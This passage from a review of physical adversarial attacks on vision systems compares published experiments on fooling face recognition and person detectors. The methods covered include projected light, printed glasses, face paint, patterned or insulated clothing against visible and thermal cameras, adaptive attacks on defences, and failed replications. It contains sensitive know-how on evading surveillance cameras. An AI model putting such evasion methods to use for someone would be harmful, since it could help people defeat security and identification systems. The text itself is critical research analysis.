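With a projector, an attacker can change most of the face at once and switch to another target without printing anything. Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, tested this with 50 people in a room with fixed lighting, using an ordinary webcam at an unstated distance. They set the threshold so that a model would accept one stranger in 10,000.

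Twenty-five people tried to pass as the actor Rowan Atkinson. When the researchers had full knowledge of the model, 23 succeeded against FaceNet and 21 against SphereFace, another open-source model. The researchers then used patterns computed on FaceNet against an unnamed commercial algorithm, and 15 of the 25 succeeded. Ten people tried dodging. All ten succeeded against both open-source models, and seven succeeded against the commercial one.

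The researchers used a generous rule to get these numbers. They filmed each attempt for about 30 seconds and counted an impersonation as successful if any captured image passed the threshold. This is reasonable for a face scanner that controls a door, but the paper gives no separate rule for dodging. Avoiding recognition in only one image from 30 seconds of video would be useless against a surveillance camera.

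The attacker also has to know the lighting at the site and calibrate the projector for it beforehand. Strong room light washed out the pattern in some attempts, and in others the projection covered so much of the face that the software no longer detected one.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, used a small portable projector and a phone camera in an office with fixed lighting. Cheap projectors blur fine detail and distort colours, and filming their light adds stripes to the image. The program that computes the pattern therefore makes neighbouring pixels similar, works in shades of grey and simulates the stripes. They tested only impersonation, on five real people and five artificial faces (two model heads and three masks), again without stating a distance. They report a success rate of "nearly 100%" on three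 models, including models not used to compute the pattern.

This result looks better than the 2020 one, but the test was easier. The researchers took three photos of each face and kept the best score. They used the thresholds that give the highest overall accuracy on a standard set of celebrity photos, and a product that guards something valuable would normally be stricter. For ArcFace, the threshold was 0.28. Real people scored 0.67 on average when the pattern was made using ArcFace, but only 0.46 or 0.47 when it was made using one of the other models. At a threshold of 0.50, the average attack without access to ArcFace would have failed.

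The calculation of the projected light starts from a grey copy of the target's photo, but the paper does not report the obvious control, which is to project that photo, unaltered, onto the attacker's face. If this worked nearly as well, the attack would be little more than an unusual way of showing a camera somebody else's picture. Jiang and colleagues also submitted ten of their photos to three commercial services, but they give only the average confidence scores, which don't show how many photos would have passed.

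### Glasses for infrared cameras

Many face scanners use near-infrared light, which is invisible to people and lets the camera work in the dark. The pictures are grey and vary little with the lighting, so an attacker has fewer ways to alter them. Cohen and Sharif (2023), in *Accessorize in the Dark*, tested whether this makes the scanners harder to fool.

Three people wore printed grey glasses in a dark room, at an unstated distance from a camera with infrared lamps around it. The researchers attacked six models with full knowledge of each and took ten photos per attack. Dodging worked in 177 of 180 photos and impersonation in 140 of 180. As a partial control, the researchers had also photographed the three people in frames without the pattern, and the models correctly identified 91% to almost 100% of faces in a test set that included those photos.

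The average for impersonation comes from almost all-or-nothing results. Of the 18 combinations of attacker, target and model, 12 worked in all ten photos and two in none. Sharif and colleagues had found much the same with their glasses in 2016. An attacker who can choose any target could look for an easy one, but someone who wants to unlock a particular person's phone cannot. These tests also had no threshold, so the models picked the most similar person on their list, however low the score.

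Cohen and Sharif then tested each of four models with glasses made for the other three. Across the twelve combinations, dodging succeeded in 0–63% of photos, averaging 26%, and impersonation in 0–37%, averaging 12%. Impersonation never transferred to or from the one model with a substantially different design. Printing also reduced the success of transferred attacks more than that of direct attacks. In one case, the pattern dodged the second model in every digital test, but in only 43% of photos of someone wearing the glasses. The researchers had not designed the patterns for transfer, and they expect known techniques would raise these rates.

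### Face paint

Paint is the least technical of these ways to apply a pattern. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) wanted a single pattern that anyone could copy to avoid recognition, for example at a protest. Their program adjusts only the width, angle and colours of stripes or chevrons. Painting a face took five to ten minutes.

They took 1,120 photos of 20 people under steady lighting, in five head poses and at two distances that the main text does not specify, and ran them through ten models:

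| Paint | Photos correctly matched, average of ten models |
|---|---|
| None | 99.5% |
| Random pattern | 94.9% |
| Computed stripes in a restricted set of colours | 82.8% |
| Computed chevrons in any colours | 80.2% |

The computed chevrons caused a failure in about 20% of comparisons, and random paint in about 5%. This is one of the few physical tests of face recognition with a proper random control, and it found one of the weakest effects. The 20% is an average over models whose results varied widely. Two versions of FaceNet matched only 49% and 55% of the faces with chevrons, while a large model of a more recent type matched 95%. The model used to compute the chevrons still matched 91%.

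The painted chevrons fooled the models less often than the researchers had expected. Before painting anyone, they had used an image generator to add the same chevrons to photographs, and the models matched only 26% of those. They had chosen chevrons because that pattern did best across all ten models in this simulation. An attacker who knew nothing about the target could not have chosen the pattern this way.

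Several participants said their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use a very strict matching threshold, which would make dodging easier. The explanation is plausible, but the reports were informal, and an attacker gains nothing when a phone rejects its owner. They also write that covering the face would be simpler in most situations and give stronger anonymity.

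### The results side by side

All the figures below come from physical tests.

| Carrier | People | One trial | Dodging, white-box | Dodging, black-box | Impersonation, white-box | Impersonation, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, Sharif and colleagues | 3 | Photo | 80–100% | Not tested | 16–100%; 0–100% with a threshold | Not tested |
| Sticker, Zheng and colleagues | 10 | Average similarity | 0.92 → 0.31 | Not reported | 0.09 → 0.30 | Increase of 0.08–0.12 |
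| Projector, Nguyen and colleagues | 50 | 30-second attempt | 100% | 70% | 78–93% | 60% |
| Portable projector, Jiang and colleagues | 5, plus 5 artificial faces | Best of three photos | Not tested | Not tested | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Infrared glasses, Cohen and Sharif | 3 | Photo | 93–100% | 0–63% | 37–100% | 0–37% |
| GaP forehead patch | 10 | Frame | Not tested | 63–72% on the model that supplied the scores; 92–99% on another | Not tested | Not tested |
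| Face paint, Borsukiewicz and colleagues | 20 | Comparison of photos | 9% | 3–51% | Not tested | Not tested |

The percentages in different rows are not directly comparable because what counts as a trial varies. For example, an impersonation that works in 16% of photos would work in about 41% of trials if each trial used three independent photos and counted as a success when at least one worked.

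Within a row, black-box attacks generally do worse than white-box ones. The main exceptions are GaP and the face paint, and in both cases FaceNet failed most often. FaceNet also failed unusually often with patterns that had not been computed to fool any model. A high black-box rate may therefore mean that the target model is easy to disturb rather than that the pattern transfers well.

These experiments show that physical adversarial examples can fool the models. Three people are enough to show this, because one working pair of glasses proves that such glasses can exist. The experiments don't show whether a product would fail, because they tested only the matching step, with a threshold the researchers chose or with none, and nobody had to get past presentation attack detection. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that checks designed for photos and masks would not cope with changing light, but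 they had not tested this.

### Why it is harder to pass as a chosen person

In all three experiments that measured success rates for the two aims on the same models, impersonation succeeded less often overall than dodging. The geometry of embeddings explains much of the difference. Suppose an embedding has 512 numbers and a bright object on the face turns it by 70 degrees in a random direction. Its similarity to the wearer's undisturbed embedding falls from 1 to $\cos 70^\circ \approx 0.34$, which is below a threshold of 0.40, so the wearer has dodged recognition. But two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically within about $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.04$ of zero. Matching one particular stranger by accident would require a cosine of 0.40, about nine times the typical deviation. Real embeddings are not spread out evenly, so accidental impersonation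 is somewhat more likely than in this example, but a random disturbance will still very rarely impersonate a chosen person.

Successful impersonation of a chosen person, at a sensible threshold, is therefore much stronger evidence than successful dodging that the calculation worked.

Impersonation also gets harder as the list of people grows, because an impersonator has to become more similar to the target than to everyone else on it, while a dodger can be matched to any wrong name. In digital tests by Cohen and Sharif, impersonation succeeded in 98.8% of attempts with ten people on the list, 95.0% with 100 and 91.0% with the full list of more than 350. On the full list, a program that only raised the similarity to the target succeeded in 84% of attempts. Reaching 91% also required lowering the similarity to the attacker's own photo and to every other person who was a close match.

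An impersonator also needs a photo of the target, which will rarely be the one the system has stored. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker finds a photo on social media, taken in different light and perhaps years earlier, and they recommend using several photos. People who only want to avoid being recognized can photograph themselves as often as they like.

Dodging was also harder to defend against than impersonation for one of the six infrared models, which had gone through adversarial training. Its developers had trained it on faces with computed patches, labelled with the correct names. Impersonation worked in only 11 of 30 photos, but dodging still worked in 29 of 30.

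## Laboratory experiments on detecting and tracking people

A pattern that defeats a person detector removes the box around the wearer's body but does not hide the face. Wu and colleagues note that their patterns leave the face, hands and legs uncovered. A surveillance system can still find the wearer's face and match it against a watchlist, unless it looks for faces only inside the body boxes. Glasses and forehead stickers may stop the software from identifying the wearer, but it still detects a person.

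Whether someone needs to hide their body or their face depends on what the camera is for. A burglar crossing a yard at night might only need to hide their body, because the alarm goes off when the software detects a person. Somebody on a police watchlist who walks through a station needs to hide their face. The experiments with clothing measured only whether a detector found the wearer's body, so they provide little evidence about the watchlist case.

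### A poster, a T-shirt and a sweatshirt

Thys and colleagues designed a hand-held patch to hide people from a detector and were, as far as they knew, the first to attempt this. In a digital test with patches pasted onto photos of pedestrians, YOLOv2 detected 87% of the people with a patch of random noise and 26% with the best computed patch, at a confidence threshold of 0.4. They also published a video of the printed patch and wrote that it seemed to work quite well as long as the holder kept it in the right position, but they gave no success rate for it.

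In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) printed an adversarial pattern on fabric instead of stiff card. Their T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of video frames, compared with 74% in a digital simulation. The patch by Thys and colleagues, which was designed for a flat sheet, worked in only 18% of frames when Xu's team printed it on a T-shirt.

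Xu and colleagues attributed the difference to the way fabric moves. They filmed a person in a T-shirt with a checkerboard print, located the corners of the squares in each frame, and calculated how the cloth had stretched and shifted between frames. Their program then applied these distortions to the adversarial pattern while computing it.

They also wanted one T-shirt that would fool both YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. A program that lowers the average loss can neglect one of the detectors, so they used a method that gives more weight to whichever detector the pattern fools least. At its extreme, the method solves

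$$\min_{p}\ \max_{i}\ L_i(p)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on detector $i$. Suppose one pattern has losses of 0.1 and 0.7 on the two detectors, and another has 0.5 on both. The first has the lower average, but the method picks the second because its worst loss is lower. That suits an attacker who doesn't know which of the two detectors a camera uses.

Wu and colleagues photographed one person in printed sweatshirts at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. Sweatshirts with patterns designed to fool the YOLOv2 detector hid the wearer from it in about 50% of photos. They did not work well against other detectors, although the same kind of pattern had done so when the researchers pasted it into image files.

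To find out what was weakening the effect, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls", which were printed photos of people that they dressed in small paper patches and photographed again. The dolls had no fabric to crease and did not change pose, yet the patches worked only slightly better than full-size posters. The researchers concluded that the camera caused most of the loss, through pixelation, compression and automatic image processing. They also tried holding a poster upside down. It had the same colours and shapes but performed poorly, so the upright poster did not work just because a large, garish object covered the body.

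Xu and colleagues say that simulating creases is essential, whereas Wu and colleagues found that it made their patterns slightly worse, both on posters and on clothing. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues measured how a real shirt deforms, while Wu and colleagues generated random creases, which made the program's task harder and may not have resembled the creases in a real shirt. Both success rates come from the teams that designed the patterns.

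### Covering the whole garment

A patch printed on the chest disappears from view when the wearer turns. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) warned that the success rate of earlier patches could drop catastrophically when the camera's angle changed. They designed a texture that can cover cloth of any shape, and made T-shirts, skirts and dresses with it.

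*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to clothing that looks like ordinary camouflage. A program designs a set of small tiles whose edges fit together and arranges them on a shirt and trousers. It then renders the outfit on a three-dimensional figure from many angles, against street scenes in sun, rain, dusk and darkness, and adjusts the tiles and their arrangement to lower the detector's confidence.

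They compared the result with older patterns in a digital test on YOLOv5. For some of these, they also repeated the pattern until it covered all the clothing:

| Pattern | Figure hidden, original design | Figure hidden, pattern repeated over all clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | 12.6% of images | 62.1% |
| Texture by Hu and colleagues | 39.1% | 96.9% |
| AdvReal, a recent patch | 72.5% | 97.2% |
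| Random camouflage | 12.8% | – |
| AdvTiles | 97.5% | – |

Much of the improvement since 2019 therefore seems to come from covering more of the body. Two of the older patterns do about as well as AdvTiles when they cover the whole body. The main advantage of AdvTiles is that it looks less odd to passers-by.

In the physical test, which covered a full circle of viewing angles, the AdvTiles outfit hid its wearer from the detector in more than 90% of images at most angles. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, and an earlier computed camouflage worked from only some angles. The paper's main text does not give the number of wearers or name the detector used in this test, so it is unclear whether that detector was the one the program had attacked.

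Even in simulation, the outfit works less well at a distance. It hid the figure in 95.9% of images at 3 metres but only 60.8% at 9 metres. Over the same range, the rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2%, because the detector misses more people when they are far away, whatever they wear. The computed pattern's advantage over random camouflage therefore shrank from 79 percentage points to 29.

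The camera's height also matters. The simulation included cameras looking down at up to 30 degrees, where the rate was 88.9%. A camera mounted 4 metres up looks down at about 42 degrees on the chest of somebody 3 metres away. When a person walks towards such a camera, the pattern is weak at first because of the distance, and the angle then becomes steeper than any that Wang and colleagues tested.

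Patterns transferred better to some detectors than to others. In digital tests, a pattern computed on YOLOv8 hid the figure from another detector, FCOS, in 97.2% of images and from the newer YOLO26 in 63.2%.

### Clothing for thermal cameras

To fool a thermal camera, an attacker has to change how warm the clothing appears. Zhu, Huang and colleagues did this in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) by fixing 36 squares of aerogel, a very good insulator, inside a thin coat. Each square was 6 centimetres wide and appeared black in the thermal image because it blocked body heat. The coat looked normal to an ordinary camera. The program that designed the pattern could change only the position and rotation of the squares.

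Eight volunteers took part in the physical tests. In the main one, they stood 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera and turned on the spot. The researchers sampled 6,000 images from 100 videos and ran them through YOLOv9, the detector that they had used to compute the arrangement:

| Clothing | Wearer hidden, indoors | Wearer hidden, outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 7.12% of images | 8.38% |
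| Squares in random positions | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Squares in computed positions | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The control with random positions makes this one of the more convincing experiments on clothing. The coats contained the same amount of the same material, so the difference of more than 50 percentage points must come from the arrangement. More insulation would not have helped. In simulation, 60 squares did slightly worse than 36, and the researchers report from earlier work that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect.

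The coat's success rate dropped quickly beyond 8 metres. It also fell from 81% to 61% when standing volunteers crossed their arms, covering part of the pattern. In weather above about 30°C, the squares become nearly as warm as the body and the pattern fades.

The coat also worked much less well on other detectors. It hid its wearer from YOLOv11 in 42% of images and from DINO, which has a different design, in 19%. Zhu and colleagues therefore made another coat, computed on three detectors together, not including YOLOv11 or DINO. It hid its wearer from YOLOv11 in 63% of images and from DINO in 57%. An attacker without access to the target detector could use the same approach, but would still be detected in about four images out of ten.

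Some systems combine a thermal camera with an ordinary one, so an attacker has to deal with both. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made a shirt and trousers from small squares, each either printed in colour to change the visible image or covered with thin aluminium film to change the thermal one. They used a program to choose which squares to cover with film and what colour to print the others.

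Five volunteers wore the clothes in groups of two to four, indoors and outdoors, between morning and nightfall. An iPhone and a thermal camera filmed them from all sides at distances of 2 to 15 metres, and the researchers took 5,220 pairs of images from the videos. They tested three detectors that merge the two pictures: at the start (early fusion), inside the network (mid-fusion) or after separate detection (late fusion). They also tested a pair of YOLOv11 detectors that work separately, one for each camera. All were detectors that they had used to compute the patterns. The figures below are the percentages of images in which the detector missed the person:

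| Worn or held | Early fusion | Mid-fusion | Late fusion | YOLOv11, visible | YOLOv11, thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 15.2 | 19.6 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Clothes with a random pattern | 15.6 | 21.5 | 15.3 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| An earlier visible-thermal patch, held | 33.4 | 33.3 | 27.6 | 21.0 | 22.2 |
| Clothes with a computed pattern | 73.5 | 76.5 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 64.4 |

The random pattern was no better than ordinary clothes, so nearly all of the effect comes from the calculation. Still, the average of 71% is well below the 99.6% that the same method achieved in simulation. The results also depend heavily on which detectors the pattern is computed on. In digital tests, patterns computed on any one of the three merging detectors hid the figure from the YOLOv11 pair in at most 1% of images. A pattern computed on all four types together had success rates of 76% to 99% on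 four types of detector not used in the calculation.

Overlapping teams at Tsinghua University in Beijing produced both thermal studies and the 2022 texture. The teams used good controls, but no other laboratory has yet confirmed the two 2026 results.

### When a person counts as hidden

These percentages depend on the rule for deciding that a detector has missed somebody. In both thermal studies, a detection counts only if its box overlaps sufficiently with the correct one. The measure is

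$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one of them covers}}$$

and it has to exceed 0.5. If the detector draws a box around only the lower 40% of the body, the IoU is 0.4 and the attack counts as a success. An intrusion alarm would probably go off anyway, because the software has reported a person in roughly the right place.

Wu and colleagues found that detectors often drew several fragmented boxes on people in patterned sweatshirts. They put cases where a box covers less than half of the person into a separate category, called partial success. Reporting these cases separately is better, because a partial success might spoil the tracker's measurements without preventing an alert.

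An attack's success rate also depends on the detector's confidence threshold. To count as a success, the thermal coat had to push YOLOv9's confidence below 0.7, whereas Thys and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for YOLOv2. Zhu and colleagues show that their success rate rises with the threshold, and they justify 0.7 as close to the usual setting. An operator worried about intruders could choose a lower threshold and accept more false alarms from dogs and shadows.

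### From single frames to video

A success rate per frame overstates how well the clothing works against video, because a surveillance system gets many chances to detect the same person. Suppose that a shirt hides its wearer in 90% of frames, and the wearer is in view for 30 frames, or two seconds at 15 frames a second. If the frames were independent, the chance that the detector never finds the wearer would be

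$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.042$$

or about 4%. With a rate of 80%, close to that of the thermal coat, it would be about 0.1%.

Real frames are correlated, since consecutive frames show almost the same pose, angle and light. If the attack always succeeded or failed in all 30 frames together, the chance of escaping detection would be 90%. The true chance is therefore between 4% and 90%, depending on how quickly conditions change. For example, if the 30 frames formed six groups of five, with the same result within each group but independent results between groups, the chance would be $0.9^6$, or about 53%.

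The wearer's chance of avoiding an alert also depends on what triggers one. Many systems ignore a single detection because it could be a false alarm, and this helps an attacker. If the software needs three detections among the 30 frames, a wearer who evades detection 90% of the time in each frame has a 41% chance of avoiding an alert, even if the frames are independent.

In the thermal experiment, the researchers took an average of 60 images from each video, at three images a second. At a success rate of 80%, the detector would still find the wearer in about 12 images over 20 seconds. Those 12 might all come from moments when the wearer stood side-on, when the coat worked less well. The coat would then help someone who could walk past the camera without turning, but not someone who had to cross its view from several directions. The published averages don't show how many wearers, if any, went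 undetected for a whole video.

### What a tracker adds

A tracker can follow a wearer across short gaps between detections because it typically predicts each person's position in the next frame and briefly keeps the track open when a detection is missing. If the gaps are longer, the system may treat one person as several, losing their history but still showing that somebody is there.

Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that corrupting a person's track can do more harm than hiding the person from the detector. If two people cross paths and the tracker swaps their identities, the error can persist for as long as both remain in view, without the attacker having to fool the detector again. They cite PapMOT, a printable patch from 2024 that targets the step that links detections across frames, but note that researchers have studied attacks on multi-person trackers much less than attacks on detectors.

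Their review, which contains no new measurements, proposes five stages of testing: digital tests on a single model, physical tests at short range, tests with different distances and cameras, tests of tracking over time, and tests that combine visible and thermal cameras with clothing that the wearer can switch on when needed. According to the review, most papers cover only the early stages. The 2026 clothing studies go further in some respects, with several distances, all-round views and, in one case, two types of camera. But their main results are averages over separate images, so they largely skip the tracking stage.

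Clothing that the wearer can switch on would make testing harder. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe a thermally activated garment from 2026 that looks harmless most of the time. An operator could watch the wearer for an hour without seeing anything wrong, and the system could still fail when the wearer activated the garment.

### Defences and how attackers adapt

One common defence uses software to find parts of the frame that resemble an adversarial patch and blank or repaint them before the person detector processes the picture. Another is adversarial training, which trains the detector on attacked pictures of people. Simpler methods blur the picture or reduce its number of shades to try to destroy the details the pattern depends on.

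In a digital test of the thermal coat, Zhu and colleagues found that none of these helped much:

| Defence | Figure still hidden |
|---|---|
| None | 86.4% of images |
| Locating patches, then blanking or repainting them (three methods) | 76.1–77.7% |
| Adversarial training | 75.1% |
| Blurring with a median filter | 81.9% |
| Reducing the number of shades | 82.5% |

The visible-thermal clothing kept a success rate of at least 70% against eight defences, three of them designed specifically for object detectors.

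Training on more attacked images would probably reduce these rates further, but also make the detector worse on normal pictures. Zhu and colleagues tested a related defence in which one tenth of the training pictures had black squares placed at random. When they raised the share to two or three tenths, the detector's average precision on normal pictures dropped by more than 10%. An operator would then miss more ordinary people to catch the rare person wearing a coat designed to evade detection.

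Perfectly blanking a pattern that covers all the clothes would also remove most of the person from the picture. Wu and colleagues found that even a plain grey rectangle covering only the torso, which they used as a control, made detectors less accurate. Repainting the area to resemble normal clothing should work better, but the software has to estimate what was there.

These tests also favour the defender, because Zhu and colleagues did not recompute the thermal pattern after adding the defences. An attacker who knows about a defence can include it in the calculation. If $D$ is the software that blanks patches, the program lowers $L(f(D(A(p,x,t))))$ instead of $L(f(A(p,x,t)))$, and so searches for a pattern that escapes the blanking and fools the detector. Where $D$ makes an abrupt yes-or-no decision, the gradient gives no useful direction, so the attacker replaces that step with a smooth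 approximation. Against adversarial training, an attacker with a copy of the newly trained detector can compute a new pattern on it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Zhang and colleagues report that a single set of clothes defeated several defences in the physical world.

An attacker has a harder task if they don't know which defence is in place or have to fool several parts of the system at once. Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend combining partial defences: a better-trained detector, a check for sudden breaks in a track, and a comparison of the visible and thermal pictures that treats a person who appears in only one of them as suspicious.

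The figures for the visible-thermal clothing roughly indicate how much such a comparison could help. The visible YOLOv11 detector missed the wearer in 61.2% of images and the thermal one in 64.4%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the wearer in only 39% of images. Depending on how the errors overlap, the figure could be anywhere from 26% to 61%. But each detector also misses about one in ten people wearing ordinary clothes, so a system that treated every disagreement as an attack would raise false alarms.

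## Replications and measurements of what is lost outside the laboratory

Nearly all the success rates for adversarial clothing come from the teams that designed it. Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, tested three patterns that others had published, and none worked. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to replicate attacks on object detectors before.

### Three reprinted patterns

Niederhut chose the T-shirt by Xu and colleagues, the sweatshirt by Wu and colleagues, and InvisibiliTee, a 2022 pattern that its designers had tested only in simulation. The T-shirt and the sweatshirt had hidden the wearer in about half of the pictures in their designers' own tests. Niederhut took zoomed-in screenshots of the patterns from the papers' PDFs, rather than using the original image files, and sent them to a clothing printer. His control was a shirt with a black-and-white checkerboard.

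One person wore each shirt on a residential pavement, 2 metres from a phone camera, and turned about 20 degrees to each side. Each clip lasted about six seconds and yielded about 200 frames. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer at a threshold of 0.40, with its average confidence in brackets:

| Shirt | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 0% (0.83) | 0% (1.00) | 0% (0.98) |
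| Copy of the T-shirt by Xu and colleagues | 0% (0.75) | 0% (1.00) | 0% (0.95) |
| Copy of the sweatshirt by Wu and colleagues | 0% (0.84) | 0% (1.00) | 0% (0.73) |
| Copy of InvisibiliTee | 0% (0.74) | 0% (1.00) | 0% (0.79) |
| Niederhut's pattern, computed on YOLOv2 | 89% (0.05) | 0% (0.99) | 0% (0.87) |
| Niederhut's pattern, computed on YOLOv3 | 53% (0.24) | 100% (0.00) | 0% (0.93) |

The copies did have some effect. The sweatshirt lowered Faster R-CNN's confidence from 0.98 to 0.73, which is still a confident detection. The drop is odd because the sweatshirt's designers had computed the pattern on YOLOv2, a different detector.

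Niederhut's own patterns repeated a small tile, 8 or 9 centimetres wide, over the whole shirt. They worked, so his printer and camera did not ruin every pattern. The patterns he copied from papers may still have failed because his copies were inaccurate. The pictures in the papers may have had much less detail than the original files, his copy of the T-shirt's patch looked smaller than the original, and he had to guess how to arrange the InvisibiliTee pattern on a real shirt.

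Size alone probably does not explain the zeros. In an earlier experiment, Niederhut used Thys and colleagues' method to compute a patch and printed it at two sizes. The larger print hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 43% of frames, and the smaller, with a little over half the area, in 22%. He concludes that larger patterns are the main reason reported success rates have risen over the years.

Lost detail is a more likely explanation. When Niederhut shrank his video frames to a quarter of their width and height, the success of his best pattern against YOLOv2 fell from 89% to 7%. At half the width and height it was still 79%, and heavy JPEG compression reduced it only to 74%. He suggests that the pictures in the papers lost detail in a similar way when they were prepared for publication. The comparison is loose, because a low-resolution picture blurs only the print, while shrinking a frame also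 blurs the wearer.

The shrinking test is more relevant to surveillance. Shrinking the frames to a quarter of their width and height leaves about as many pixels on the shirt as filming the wearer from 8 metres instead of 2. However, Niederhut did not film anyone at 8 metres, and the detector's average confidence in the shrunken frames was 0.49, not far above his threshold. An operator with a threshold of 0.50 would have missed the wearer more often.

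The YOLOv2 pattern never hid the wearer from YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN. Wu and colleagues had found much better transfer between detectors in digital tests. Niederhut thinks the results differ because they reported average precision, which also falls when a detector puts the box in the wrong place, while he counted only complete misses.

### Two hundred frames from one clip

Frames filmed a thirtieth of a second apart are almost the same picture. If Niederhut's 200 frames were independent trials, a success rate of 89% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. If instead the wearer's pose changes enough to matter only every half second, the clip contains about 13 independent observations, and the margin grows to about 17 points.

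Even the wider margin describes only this person, in this shirt, on this pavement. To say anything about wearers in general, a researcher has to film more of them. Statisticians use a simple formula for observations that come in groups:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of frames, $m$ is the number of frames in each clip, and $\rho$ is the correlation between frames from the same clip. The result, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent trials that would provide the same information. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, one clip of 200 frames is equivalent to about two independent trials, while ten frames from each of 20 people are equivalent to about 36. A researcher with a single clip cannot estimate $\rho$ for this purpose, because that requires comparing clips.

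Studies often count video frames as if they were independent trials. *Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch* (2024) filmed each posture for 30 seconds and calculated the success rate from the resulting 300 frames. It did vary the conditions, with four postures in each of four places, but 16 recordings is a more accurate sample size than 4,800 frames.

Counting frames also does not show how long the wearer stays hidden without a break. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a study of attacks on self-driving cars, measures the longest continuous period in which the detector misses a pedestrian. The pedestrian wore the patch on an A4 sheet, and the researchers checked that a blank sheet did not hide the pedestrian.

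*UV-Attack* (2025) objects to the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, which it argues overstated the success of most earlier attacks.

### Size, angle and light

Schack and colleagues changed the conditions one at a time to find out what makes a patch fail. They arranged a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person in a room, and printed two kinds of patch on ordinary paper. A "global" patch can go anywhere in the scene and is meant to suppress every detection, while a "local" patch has to overlap the object it hides.

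Patch size made a large difference. YOLOv5's confidence in detecting the person in the picture was 0.70 without a patch, 0.68 with a local patch 4 centimetres wide, 0.17 with a 7-centimetre patch, and zero with an 11-centimetre patch. The researchers used patches of random noise to check that the larger adversarial patches did not work simply by covering the picture.

Moderate rotation weakened the patches. The global patch tolerated about 40 degrees around two axes but only 20 around the third. Turning the local patch by 30 degrees raised the detector's confidence in the person from 0.19 to as much as 0.52, depending on the direction. At a threshold of 0.40, a score of 0.52 would count as a detection, though Schack and colleagues describe the patch as performing relatively well.

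Brightness had opposite effects on the two patches. The global patch stopped working when the scene became so bright that the camera overexposed it. The local patch on the picture of the person worked better in brighter light, with the detector's confidence falling from 0.63 in the dimmest light to 0.01 in the brightest. The researchers had deliberately fixed the camera's exposure, whereas surveillance cameras normally adjust it. Overexposure would therefore matter mainly where the camera can't adjust enough, such as at a dark doorway with sunlight behind it.

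Coloured light was the hardest condition to imitate. The global patch failed under a lamp set to shades between blue and magenta. Changing the hue of the image file instead caused only slight disturbances, and at different hues. The researchers then trained a small neural network to find the digital settings that best matched the lamp. In one comparison, YOLOv3 had a mean average precision (average precision averaged across all object categories) of 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the digital imitation. A higher figure means a less effective patch, so the imitation made the patch look much stronger than it was.

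Schack and colleagues call this a discrepancy of 64%. It is the gap as a share of the real figure:

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.14}{0.40} = 0.65$$

The small difference from 64% presumably comes from rounding. The figure does not mean that 64% of patches failed, or that an attack lost 64 percentage points. It is also weak evidence of how large the gap usually is, because the network that imitated the lamp had only 28 pictures (23 for training, four for validation and one for testing). A better imitation might have narrowed the gap.

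### What printing takes away

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured the same patches before and after printing. They computed patches for five objects, including a model car and a cup, and filmed them from half a metre away. The figures are the detector's average confidence:

| Detector | No patch | Patch added to the image file | Same patch, printed |
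|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Printing removed about four fifths of the effect on YOLOv3 and three quarters of the effect on Faster R-CNN, even with an industrial printer costing about $35,000. But the researchers used the default settings of a public software library, and the patches were weak even in digital form, leaving the detectors fairly confident. A stronger pattern would have had more effect left after the same loss.

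Biton and colleagues attribute the loss to printed colours and camera noise. They report that 99% of a patch's pixels changed between the file and the photographed print. But this count includes even the smallest change, and 78% of pixels also changed between two photos of an untouched scene taken 30 seconds apart. The size of the changes is a better measure. The largest change to any pixel averaged 221 out of a possible 255 for the prints, and 75 for the untouched scene.

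Their remedy was to replace the printer with a projector. It projects the current pattern onto the object, a camera photographs the result, and the program uses the photograph to adjust the pattern for the next projection. The program no longer has to predict how the colours will look, because the camera records them at every step.

Projected patches worked much better than printed ones. On four objects, YOLOv3's confidence ranged from 0.65 to 1.00 with printed patches and from 0 to 0.26 with projected ones. However, the camera had two lenses, and when the researchers took the higher confidence from the two views, the range for projected patches rose to between 0.13 and 0.59, so a small change of viewpoint undid part of the attack. Outdoors, a projected pattern completely hid a parked car from YOLOv4 and lowered its confidence in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39.

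The comparison was with objects that had no light projected on them, so some of the effect may come from the powerful projector's glare. In separate tests on the model car, the median reduction in confidence was under 1% at half a metre and 77% at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres the detector missed the car even without the attack, so the attack worked best near the limit of the detector's range.

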